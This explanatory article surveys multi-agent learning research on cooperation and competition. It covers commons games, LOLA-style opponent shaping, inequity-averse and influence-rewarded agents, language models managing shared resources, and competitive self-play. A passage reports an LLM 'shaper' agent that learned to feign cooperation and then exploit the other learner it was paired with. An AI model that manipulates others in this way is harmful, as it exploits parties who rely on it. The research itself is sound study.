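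REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, says the rules make it fairly obvious why the agents cooperate in one game and less in the other. That is fair for scarcity and the team bonus, whose effects go in the direction anyone would guess. But the post reverses the effect of more complex strategies, saying that they increase cooperation in Gathering and reduce it in Wolfpack. This mistake suggests that the effect was not obvious and was probably worth testing.

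### A stock of apples that can run out

In Gathering, an apple grows back after a fixed delay, no matter how much the agents eat. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) changed this rule in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In their commons game, the chance that an apple grows back at a given spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 0.1 with more than four apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none. The average wait is therefore ten steps when more than four apples remain nearby and a hundred when only one or two do. Once a patch has no apples left, it stays bare until the next episode. The agent that eats the last apple gets the whole reward for it, but all the agents lose the apples that would have grown there.

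The agents were again independent learners with small DQNs. Their beam was wider, at five squares across, and a single hit removed an agent for 25 steps without directly affecting reward. In earlier laboratory studies, people could fine each other. Perolat and colleagues used removal instead because it affects play itself and not just the score.

One agent's reward is a poor guide to how such a group is doing, so they introduced four measures:

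- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, it is 0.75.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady gathering through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, and steady gathering that stops halfway because the apples are gone gives about 250.
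- Peace is the average number of agents that are in play and not serving a time-out.

An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved about clumsily, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. In the second phase, they had become so good at gathering that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began doing so when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original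 levels.

Conflict helped because it kept some of the agents out of the game at any moment, so fewer were collecting apples. The agents had not learned to hold back for each other's sake. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the groups often used up the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability stayed considerably lower. This control experiment qualifies their suggestion that trial-and-error learning may itself be "a powerful mechanism for promoting sustainable use of the commons", because the recovery depended on a tool that the designers had provided.

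It also complicates the idea of defection, because firing counts as defecting in Gathering, but in the commons game some firing left the group better off. To find out how much, Perolat and colleagues plotted the average rewards of taggers and non-taggers against the number of each, in a graph called a Schelling diagram. Late in training, a tagger did better than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group's total reward was highest when seven agents did not tag, so individual incentives still led to more conflict than was good for the group.

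### Territory and inequality

People have a reason to look after a resource if nobody else can take it. To see whether agents would create something like ownership, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map. It moved over a smaller area than they did, kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues compare this with lobster fisheries, where people have divided the water into territories, and with laboratory games in which human players did the same.

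They then gave every agent the beam again and varied the walls. On one map, each of four regions had a single entrance, which made it easy to defend. Another map had extra entrances, and a third had no inner walls. The apples were in the same places on all three. Rewards were more unequal when regions were easier to defend, because the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded on the basic single-entrance map. On a fourth map, where one region had denser apples that grew back faster, the other agents never caught up. With more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage. The agents had the same abilities and reward function throughout, so the layout determined whether a lucky start led to lasting inequality.

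*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) allows a partial comparison. It rebuilds nine social dilemmas, most of them derived from DeepMind's later benchmark Melting Pot, to run much faster on graphics processors. The researchers varied how much each agent's reward depended on what the others earned. The figures below are average returns for four of the games at different weights on another agent's reward, relative to the agent's own. At a weight of 0, each agent receives only its own reward, and at a weight of 1, all agents share one reward.

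| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

Harvest is a version of the commons game. When agents received only their own rewards, the rooms made almost no difference, and agents left fewer than two apples on the map on average. When another agent's reward counted a quarter as much as an agent's own, returns more than doubled in the rooms but barely changed on the open map. Guo and colleagues used PPO and different maps, so they did not repeat the 2017 experiment, but their result suggests that walls alone won't lead selfish learners to protect a resource, and that the effect of walls depends on the reward.

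Sharing more of the reward does not always improve results. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. A sharing weight of 0.5 worked best there, perhaps because an agent that receives everyone's reward cannot easily tell which of its own actions earned it. In Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or gold together for a higher reward, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly the full benefit.

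Guo and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams, and they too labelled agents by how they had trained, with agents from the shared-reward condition as cooperators and those from the individual condition as defectors. On the open Harvest map, one defector was enough to ruin the others' returns, because it ate the last apple in patches that the cooperators were sparing. In the version with rooms, it took more than one defector, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

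### Language models with a shared resource

Researchers have since run similar tests with large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given passage. These agents read a description of the situation and reply with a decision. They do not learn from reward during the experiment, so their behaviour reflects their earlier training, and the wording of the description becomes part of the environment.

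In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim. Like Perolat and colleagues, they judged each group by several measures instead of a single score. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

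GPT-4o did best of the models they tested, and its groups kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Groups of smaller models usually exhausted it in the first month. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic and would have been the same game to a learner that saw only numbers and rewards. The language models did worse in them, though, and Piatti and colleagues suspect that keeping track of both grass and sheep is harder than counting fish.

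Among the more successful models, removing the discussion increased overuse by 22%. A newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut the survival rate of GPT-4o groups from 53% to 33%. Groups survived four months longer on average when the agents were also told, in one sentence, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues describe this as universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount as a number, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning and how much from not having to calculate that amount. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study that reuses GovSim, removes both the discussion and this hint.

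Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario, running each setting three times. Large models kept the lake from being overfished with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. When the researchers mixed models in one group, weaker models could come to behave more like the stronger ones, so a model's cooperation in this game also depends on the other models in its group.

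*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to DeepMind's method. The experiment varies only how fast a resource renews itself. Four copies of the same model, from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family, act as households that draw electricity from a common reserve for 24 rounds. Each has to keep its own supply running, and they cannot communicate. Together they need 11 kilowatt-hours per round beyond what they produce. The reserve can replace at most 13.75 kilowatt-hours per round in the most generous condition, and 11, 10 and 9.17 in the other three. The reserve renews itself fastest when half full, so the researchers measured how far it fell below that level on average, as a fraction.

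All three families preserved the reserve when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours, but overdrew it in both scarcer conditions. The average shortfall was between 0.13 and 0.36 when the reserve could replace at most 10 kilowatt-hours, and between 0.39 and 0.58 when it could replace at most 9.17. The households could have avoided the shortfalls by cutting their flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

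Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish households would do if they planned ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95, such households sustained the reserve in every condition. At 0.90, they ran it down, with shortfalls of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions. The models therefore behaved like impatient optimisers. This does not show that they value the future less, because a model that failed to work out the consequences of its requests could behave the same way. Piatti and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the collapses in GovSim.

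In this calculation, patience protects the resource because a household that draws less today leaves a reserve that produces more tomorrow. In Gathering, patience made agents more aggressive. An agent there gains nothing by sparing its rival, since the apples return on schedule anyway, and the main benefit of looking further ahead is more time alone with them.

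## Experiments that change the agents' motives or learning rule

Independent learners usually defected in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In DeepMind's commons game, they kept the apples growing only by knocking each other out of play. From September 2017, researchers at both laboratories kept the rules of such games the same but changed the agents' motives or how they learned. If a change led to cooperation, it might be what the independent learners had lacked.

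### Learning that allows for the other agent's learning

Foerster and colleagues, at OpenAI and the University of Oxford, built a learner that accounts for how the other agent is about to change its policy. They called the method learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). An "opponent" here is any other agent, including a potential partner.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the discounted rewards the agents can expect, each of which depends on both sets of weights. An independent learner moves its weights in the direction that raises its own value fastest while the other agent stands still:

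change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to agent 1's weights and δ is the step size. If agent 2 learns in the same way, with step size η, its next step will be:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

A LOLA agent maximises the value it will have after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, a first-order expansion gives:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

The extra term multiplies agent 2's movement by the benefit of that movement to agent 1. Agent 1 has some control over it, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 treats it. Foerster and colleagues substitute the formula for Δθ₂ and differentiate with respect to θ₁, holding ∇₂V₁ constant for simplicity. The result is the LOLA rule:

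change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the independent learner's step. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change agent 2's learning step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's expected return.

Suppose each agent has a single weight, and agent 1's weight controls how readily it answers cooperation with cooperation. The numbers in this example are invented. Raising the weight reduces agent 1's value at a rate of 0.1, because agent 1 exploits agent 2 less often. It also strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 0.3, and agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1. If η is 0.5, the second term contributes 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the total is +0.2. A LOLA agent would therefore raise the weight, whereas an independent learner would lower it.

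The main test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent scored −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 0 and the other scored −3. The agents remembered only the previous round, so a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers trained 50 pairs of each kind, using either exact gradients or gradients estimated from sampled play.

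| Learners | Probability of tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Independent, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The rewards, which are the clearer measure, show that agents defected almost constantly without LOLA and mostly cooperated with it. The 20.8% cannot be the share of independent pairs that cooperated, since that would have raised their average reward to about −1.8. In matching pennies, LOLA agents with exact gradients played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while independent learners never settled on it.

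Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a selfish agent would benefit from using LOLA. Switching to LOLA raised an agent's average reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against an independent learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. An agent that went one level further and anticipated a LOLA learner's step did slightly worse than a LOLA agent would have. The researchers tried only gradient-based rivals and expected that a broader search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

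### The Coin Game

The Coin Game poses a similar dilemma, but cooperating takes several moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid that holds one coin at a time, either red or blue. Picking up any coin earns an agent 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. When both agents try to grab every coin, half the coins go to the agent of the other colour, so the pair earns 1 − 2 × ½ = 0 points per coin on average. If a share p of the coins goes to the agent of the same colour, the pair earns an average of 2p − 1 points per coin.

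Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, which corresponds to 0.6 points per coin for the pair. But these agents could read the weights of each other's networks. When they had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions, the own-colour share fell to around 60%, or 0.2 points per coin. Inference adds noise, and it can never recover the exact weights, because many different weights produce the same behaviour.

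LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an independent learner. This assumption was false for both agents in the experiments that produced cooperation, because two LOLA agents trained together.

The Coin Game result has not held up well. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report that bugs in the original program, including one that always settled ties in the red agent's favour, make the published results irreproducible. In their corrected version, agents using a later form of LOLA quickly learned to defect all the time. That test also used a different network and shorter episodes, so the bugs may not account for the whole difference. Zhao and colleagues did reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma result, so it is the firmer evidence for LOLA.

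### Envy and guilt

People often cooperate when selfish calculation advises against it, and economists explain part of this by a dislike of unequal outcomes. DeepMind researchers gave that dislike to learning agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). They started from a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999. If N players receive rewards r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is:

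Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players. The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, loosely called envy, and the β term penalizes it for having more, loosely called guilt. If an agent has 4 apples and four others have 8, 4, 4 and 0, the envy term with α at 5 subtracts 5/4 × 4 = 5 and, applied alone, leaves a utility of −1. The guilt term with β at 0.05, also applied alone, subtracts 0.05 and leaves 3.95. These values of α and β gave the best results.

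Agents collect apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of reward that fade over time. Each step multiplies an agent's total by γλ, where γ is the discount factor and λ a second constant, and adds any new reward. The penalty applies at every step, which helps explain how a β as small as 0.05 can affect behavior. If γλ were 0.95, one apple's contributions to the total would add up to 20 over all steps. For an agent that stayed ahead of all the others, the guilt penalties for that apple would eventually total 0.05 × 20 = 1, ignoring discounting, which equals the reward for the apple.

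Groups of five agents played two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest is a version of the earlier commons game. In Cleanup, waste keeps flowing into a river, and apples grow in a separate field only if the river is clean enough. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so at least one agent has to clean first, and while it cleans it leaves the apples to the others. In both games, agents could fine each other with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

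The researchers checked that the games were social dilemmas by restricting what some agents could do. In Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they stopped some agents from gathering where apples were sparse. This controls the relevant behaviour directly, which improves on the 2017 practice of labelling agents by the world they had trained in.

In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more than ordinary agents did. Envy had no such effect. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five was envious, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. But each fine destroyed 51 points, which cancelled a large part of the gain in apples.

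Hughes and colleagues attribute the contrast to what cooperation requires in each game. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because more apples then grow for the others. A fine can discourage eating apples, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples alone, and a fine suits this well because it comes just as an agent overharvests.

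When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. An agent that strips a patch bare is rewarded now and suffers later, and trial-and-error learning connects the two poorly. Guilt and envy help by penalising agents while the harm is being done. However, guilt worked only if nearly every agent had it, because a selfish agent could exploit the guilty ones.

### A reward for influencing others

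Inequity-averse agents need to see everyone's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a motive that would work without this information. They rewarded an agent for causally influencing other agents' actions, in addition to its reward for apples.

When agent k acts, the program calculates how likely agent j is to choose each of its own actions in response. It then does the same for counterfactual actions, which k could have taken instead, and averages j's probabilities according to how likely k was to take each action. The average describes how j would behave if it took no account of k. The influence reward is the difference between j's actual probabilities and this average, as given by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

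Suppose that k is equally likely to go left or right and that j goes the same way as k with probability 0.9. Averaged over k's two options, j goes each way half the time. The reward for k is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j's choice did not depend on k's, the reward would be zero.

In the first of three experiments, only some agents received the influence reward, and the program read the influenced agents' networks directly. Groups with influencers collected more than ordinary agents in both Cleanup and Harvest. They also did better than agents that could see each other's actions but received no influence reward. In one successful Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could learn from its movements about apples that the neighbour could not see.

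The second experiment let agents send messages and used the influence reward to train only the choice of message. In Cleanup, this worked best when the reward for apples was not used to train the messages. Agents that were influenced more also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. But they calculated the correlations across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, and a setting that helps agents learn well in general could raise both influence and reward.

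In the third experiment, each agent trained its own model to predict the other agents' actions and used it to estimate its influence on them, so no agent needed access to another's network. Agents rewarded for influence exceeded the previous best collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, both from the work on inequity aversion.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another without cooperating, for example by blocking its path. They argue that this is less likely with messages, because a listener rewarded only for collecting apples has no reason to respond to a message that doesn't help it. They add that this argument may depend on repeated contact, since a speaker that misleads its listeners would lose its influence over time.

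### How much of the cooperation was built in

A guilty agent's cleaning of the river is emergent in the strict sense, because no term in its reward function directly rewards cleaning. But the designers did reward equality, a motive already close to the result, since the quickest way for an agent that is ahead in Cleanup to restore equality is to clean.

Hughes and colleagues defend giving agents a dislike of inequality. They say the obvious alternative, giving every agent the group's total reward, "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism on the individual level". They wanted to know which individual tendencies lead groups to cooperate, and they took this one from experiments on people instead of inventing one for the game. This is a fair defence of the method, but the finding concerns only the consequences of a dislike of inequality. They leave open whether such a dislike could itself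 evolve among learning agents.

The influence reward comes even closer to rewarding coordination directly. Jaques and colleagues show that, on average, it rewards agents for making their actions statistically dependent on each other. It does not reward restraint or cleaning, so the higher apple counts are a more interesting finding than the coordination.

LOLA has a better claim to emergence because its agents still maximise only their own reward. Foerster and colleagues say that their agents learn to cooperate "out of self-interest". They contrast this with Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, which builds in reciprocity by training one cooperative and one defecting policy and programming the agent to switch between them as in tit-for-tat. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not compare their method with inequity aversion or social influence, because changing agents' objectives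 can make them cooperate unconditionally, even with a defector.

The learning rule is also a design choice. Work on LOLA's successors showed that its cooperation often depended on technical details unrelated to the game, which makes the result less impressive.

### Repairing LOLA

One such detail is how the program represents a policy. Two neural networks can have different weights and yet cooperate with the same probability in every situation, but after a LOLA step they can behave differently from each other. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the original one. LOLA agents that used a simple table of probabilities always learned tit-for-tat once the researchers had tuned the settings. Agents that used neural networks cooperated only 41% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, averaged over 20 runs.

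Their replacement, POLA, limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour rather than its weights, much as PPO does. With neural networks, the figure rose to 99%. These agents were more forgiving than tit-for-tat, since they cooperated 45% of the time after the other agent had exploited them. In the corrected Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum reward with each other and refused to cooperate with an agent that took every coin. The method needs a lot of computation because each update requires many rounds of simulated play.

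*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) addressed LOLA's mistaken assumption that the opponent is an independent learner. An agent could instead assume that its opponent uses LOLA, or that its opponent assumes the same of it, and so on, but the resulting sequence of updates may not converge. COLA trains two neural networks to produce a pair of updates that are each the right response to the other. It converged for a wider range of look-ahead rates (the size of the step an agent expects its opponent to take).

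At a low rate, every method the researchers tried ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At a high rate, COLA agents came close to the best total reward. Cooperation therefore depended on a rate that the researchers chose and that is not part of the game. Earlier researchers had blamed the false assumption for LOLA's "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to steer the other without adapting to being steered, but correcting the assumption did not stop this behaviour.

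*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the opponent prefers actions with a high estimated value, as in Q-learning, so it doesn't need to predict the opponent's learning step. If a LOQA agent defects after the opponent defects, defection becomes less valuable to the opponent, which then does it less. In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 against one that always defected. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA. On larger grids, where retaliation takes more steps, all LOQA runs met the researchers' strictest standard up to six by six, while no POLA run met it beyond three by three.

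*Advantage Alignment*, the next method in this line, makes the reciprocity easy to see. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) proves that LOLA and LOQA both implicitly do what it does openly, which is to replace agent 1's advantage in the policy gradient with:

A₁(t) + κ · A₂(t) · S(t)

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the advantages of the current action for the two agents, κ is a positive constant, and S(t) is a discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.3 for agent 1 and 0.6 for agent 2, and κ is 0.5. If agent 1 has done well and S is 2, the total is +0.3, so the action becomes more likely. If agent 1 has done badly and S is −2, the total is −0.9, so the action becomes less likely. In effect, the rule trains agent 1 to help agent 2 after being treated well and to harm it after being treated badly.

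Advantage Alignment's formula is derived from an assumption about how opponents choose actions, so nobody wrote tit-for-tat into it directly. But *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), which applies the method to a simulation of climate investment, finds that it works at least partly because it has "a strong initial bias towards cooperative strategies". This is good evidence that the learning rule supplies some of the cooperation in Advantage Alignment. The bias comes with a particular way of estimating advantages, however, and may not extend to LOLA.

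### Language models that train against each other

Language models tend to cooperate from the start, unlike small networks, which begin with random behaviour and have to discover cooperation. Ordinary reinforcement learning can remove this tendency. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models in three two-player games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they called the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models could not just repeat the usual advice. In another game, Trust-and-Split, each player has private information about how much it values some coins, sends one message and then proposes how to divide them.

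When each model maximised its own reward, the agents became greedy in all three games. They could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that had not trained on the games and cooperated too readily. With Advantage Alignment, the agents earned more together and punished greedy partners. A greedy learner trained against a fixed copy of such an agent failed to exploit it. Training requires information about the other agents' rewards, but the finished model uses only what it can observe.

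An agent that can steer another learner can also use that ability to exploit it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired an independent learner with a "shaper", both built on Gemma 2, a small Google model. The independent learner updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five of these 20-round blocks, so its training rewarded it for how its play affected the opponent's learning.

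| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a higher payoff to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. Its opponent ended up worse off than if both had defected. In the Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, the shaper led both players to the better equilibrium, which 90% of the independent pairs had failed to reach. It did the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma after the researchers changed its own payoff. When they instead rewarded it with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium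 shifted to one in which the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected.

These results limit what we can infer from LOLA. Agents reciprocated when both took the other's learning into account, but a sufficiently capable shaper had little reason to reciprocate with an independent learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two possible actions and no conversation. Larger models might be harder to exploit or better at exploiting.

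Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without building in assumptions about how the other agent learns. They trained sequence models, which can adjust their behaviour to earlier events in an episode, against a varied set of co-players. The agents learned to adapt to each co-player within an episode, while their weights stayed fixed. An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted, because a co-player can act so that the agent does best by giving in. When both agents adapted, each had a reason to put pressure on the other, and this mutual pressure led them to cooperate. Among the methods that followed LOLA, this is the one whose cooperation can most justifiably be called emergent, although it depends on the variety of co-players that the researchers supplied.

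## Demonstrations of physical skill learned through competition

Agents with opposed rewards gain nothing by cooperating, but each has to keep improving because its rival does. In October 2017, Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI used competition to train simulated bodies to wrestle, block and take penalty kicks. They hoped it would produce physical skills for which it is hard to design individual rewards.

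### Two bodies and four games

Each agent had the body of either a simulated ant, which has four legs and eight powered joints, or a simulated humanoid, which has 17 powered joints and falls over easily. Each agent received its own joint angles and speeds, the forces acting on its body, and its opponent's relative position and joint angles. The agent's policy network controlled the joints directly, so an untrained humanoid could not stand.

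| Game | Task | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Two agents face each other, and each tries to reach the far side first | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser, −1,000 for both if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to get past a blocker | Runner: 1,000 for getting through, otherwise −1,000. Blocker: 1,000 for stopping the runner and staying upright, 0 for stopping it but falling, −1,000 for failing |
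| Sumo | Each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser, −1,000 for both in a draw |
| Kick and Defend | One agent takes a penalty kick and the other defends the goal | 1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser, plus bonuses for the defender |

In sumo, a draw carries the same penalty for each agent as a defeat, so neither has a reason to play for one. In the goalkeeping game, the defender received 1,000 for a successful defence, plus 500 if it had touched the ball and 500 if it was still standing afterwards. The researchers chose these bonuses to make the play look realistic, so the defender's style partly reflects their taste.

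Each agent learned separately with PPO. Each round of training used 409,600 steps of play because large batches partly average out the noise that a changing opponent adds to the learning signal.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, ants in Run to Goal blocked each other and used their legs to topple the opponent, while humanoids mostly avoided each other and ran. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise its hand and the runner eventually learned to duck. Sumo humanoids adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to fool the defender. The reward had no terms for ducking, head-butting or feinting, so these behaviours are emergent in the strict sense.

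### Standing up before fighting

Competition alone would not have got the humanoids started, because random movements almost never win a match. Bansal and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, with an exploration reward, s, at every step that they gradually faded out:

r(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · R(t)

R is the competition reward, which is zero until the last step of a match, and α falls steadily to zero over 500 training iterations, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. In a typical run, agents received the exploration reward for only about the first 10 to 15% of training.

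OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the post that announced the work, explains that the researchers made the sumo version from an existing reward for walking by removing the speed term and subtracting the agent's distance from the centre of the ring. A humanoid earned 5 points per step while upright and lost 5 per step while down, apart from small penalties for effort and impact. With α at 0.5, an upright humanoid one unit from the centre would earn about 2 points per step, and a win would add 500 at the end.

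Some of these rewards were specific to one game, although the post describes them as help with behaviours such as standing and moving forward. The kicker earned more reward as it approached the ball and as the ball approached the goal. The blocker's reward rose with the runner's distance from the goal. Early in training, these agents therefore also learned the aim of their game from a reward written for it.

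To test how much the exploration reward shaped the final behaviour, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept it throughout, alongside the competition reward. These agents lost clearly to agents whose exploration reward had been phased out. In sumo, they learned only to stand and move towards the centre. Defenders stayed on their feet but didn't defend, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. The sumo result makes sense because standing at the centre for 200 steps yields about as much reward as a win.

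Agents that received more of the exploration reward played worse, so that reward cannot have produced the skilled play by itself. Competition improved agents that could already stand and move, but the researchers found the exploration reward crucial because agents without it could not discover the competition reward.

### Which opponents to train against

Each agent trained against older versions of its rival as well as the latest one, because training against only the latest version had let one side gain a permanent lead. To find out how old the opponents should be, Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents with four different ranges of past opponents and matched them against each other. The table gives each agent's average share of wins against the other three.

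| Opponents in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Most recent fifth of the history | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Most recent half of the history | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Whole history | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The researchers explain that ants did best against opponents from the whole training history because even an untrained ant may be a useful opponent in a small ring. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so practice against it teaches little. Nobody could therefore have picked the best range of opponents from the rules of sumo alone.

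Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, compared three common rules for choosing a training opponent: the latest, the best past one or a random past one. They added a fourth rule, under which several agents train at once and each meets whichever of the others is hardest for it. In a simple soccer game on a grid, agents that met random past opponents learned most slowly, since they spent many games on weak ones. The fourth rule did best there and in ant sumo, but it needs more computing. Training a population of four took 10.8 hours, compared with about 2.4 for one run under the older rules. The ants began by imitating agents that earlier researchers had trained, so the sumo experiment doesn't show which rule works best from scratch.

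Varying the environment involved a similar trade-off. Kickers trained with the ball always in the same place learned a kick that worked only from there. When the starting positions of the ball and both agents varied widely, the kickers did not learn to kick at all. Bansal and colleagues solved this by starting with little variation and gradually increasing it.

Agents also adapted too closely to one opponent and did badly against agents from runs with other random seeds. Later attacks on the sumo and blocking agents showed this weakness more clearly. Training three policies together, each against current and past versions of all three, produced clearly better humanoid wrestlers than training each policy alone. It made little difference for ants, perhaps because ants from different runs behave similarly.

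### More complex than the environment?

Bansal and colleagues report win rates and, in one test, the time before a fall, but they do not measure the "complexity" in the paper's title. Their evidence for it is descriptions and selected video highlights. They mention that different seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour, but do not say how many runs produced ducking or feinting. They also do not test whether the kicker's quick movements made the defender more likely to go the wrong way, which would be the best evidence of a feint.

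One test measured how long a humanoid trained in sumo could stay upright in simulated wind, with no opponent. A gust struck it every 50 steps and faded by a tenth per step. At the lowest force, the humanoid lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for one trained alone to walk. At the highest force, the averages were 123 and 95. OpenAI exaggerated the difference when it wrote in its post that agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately".

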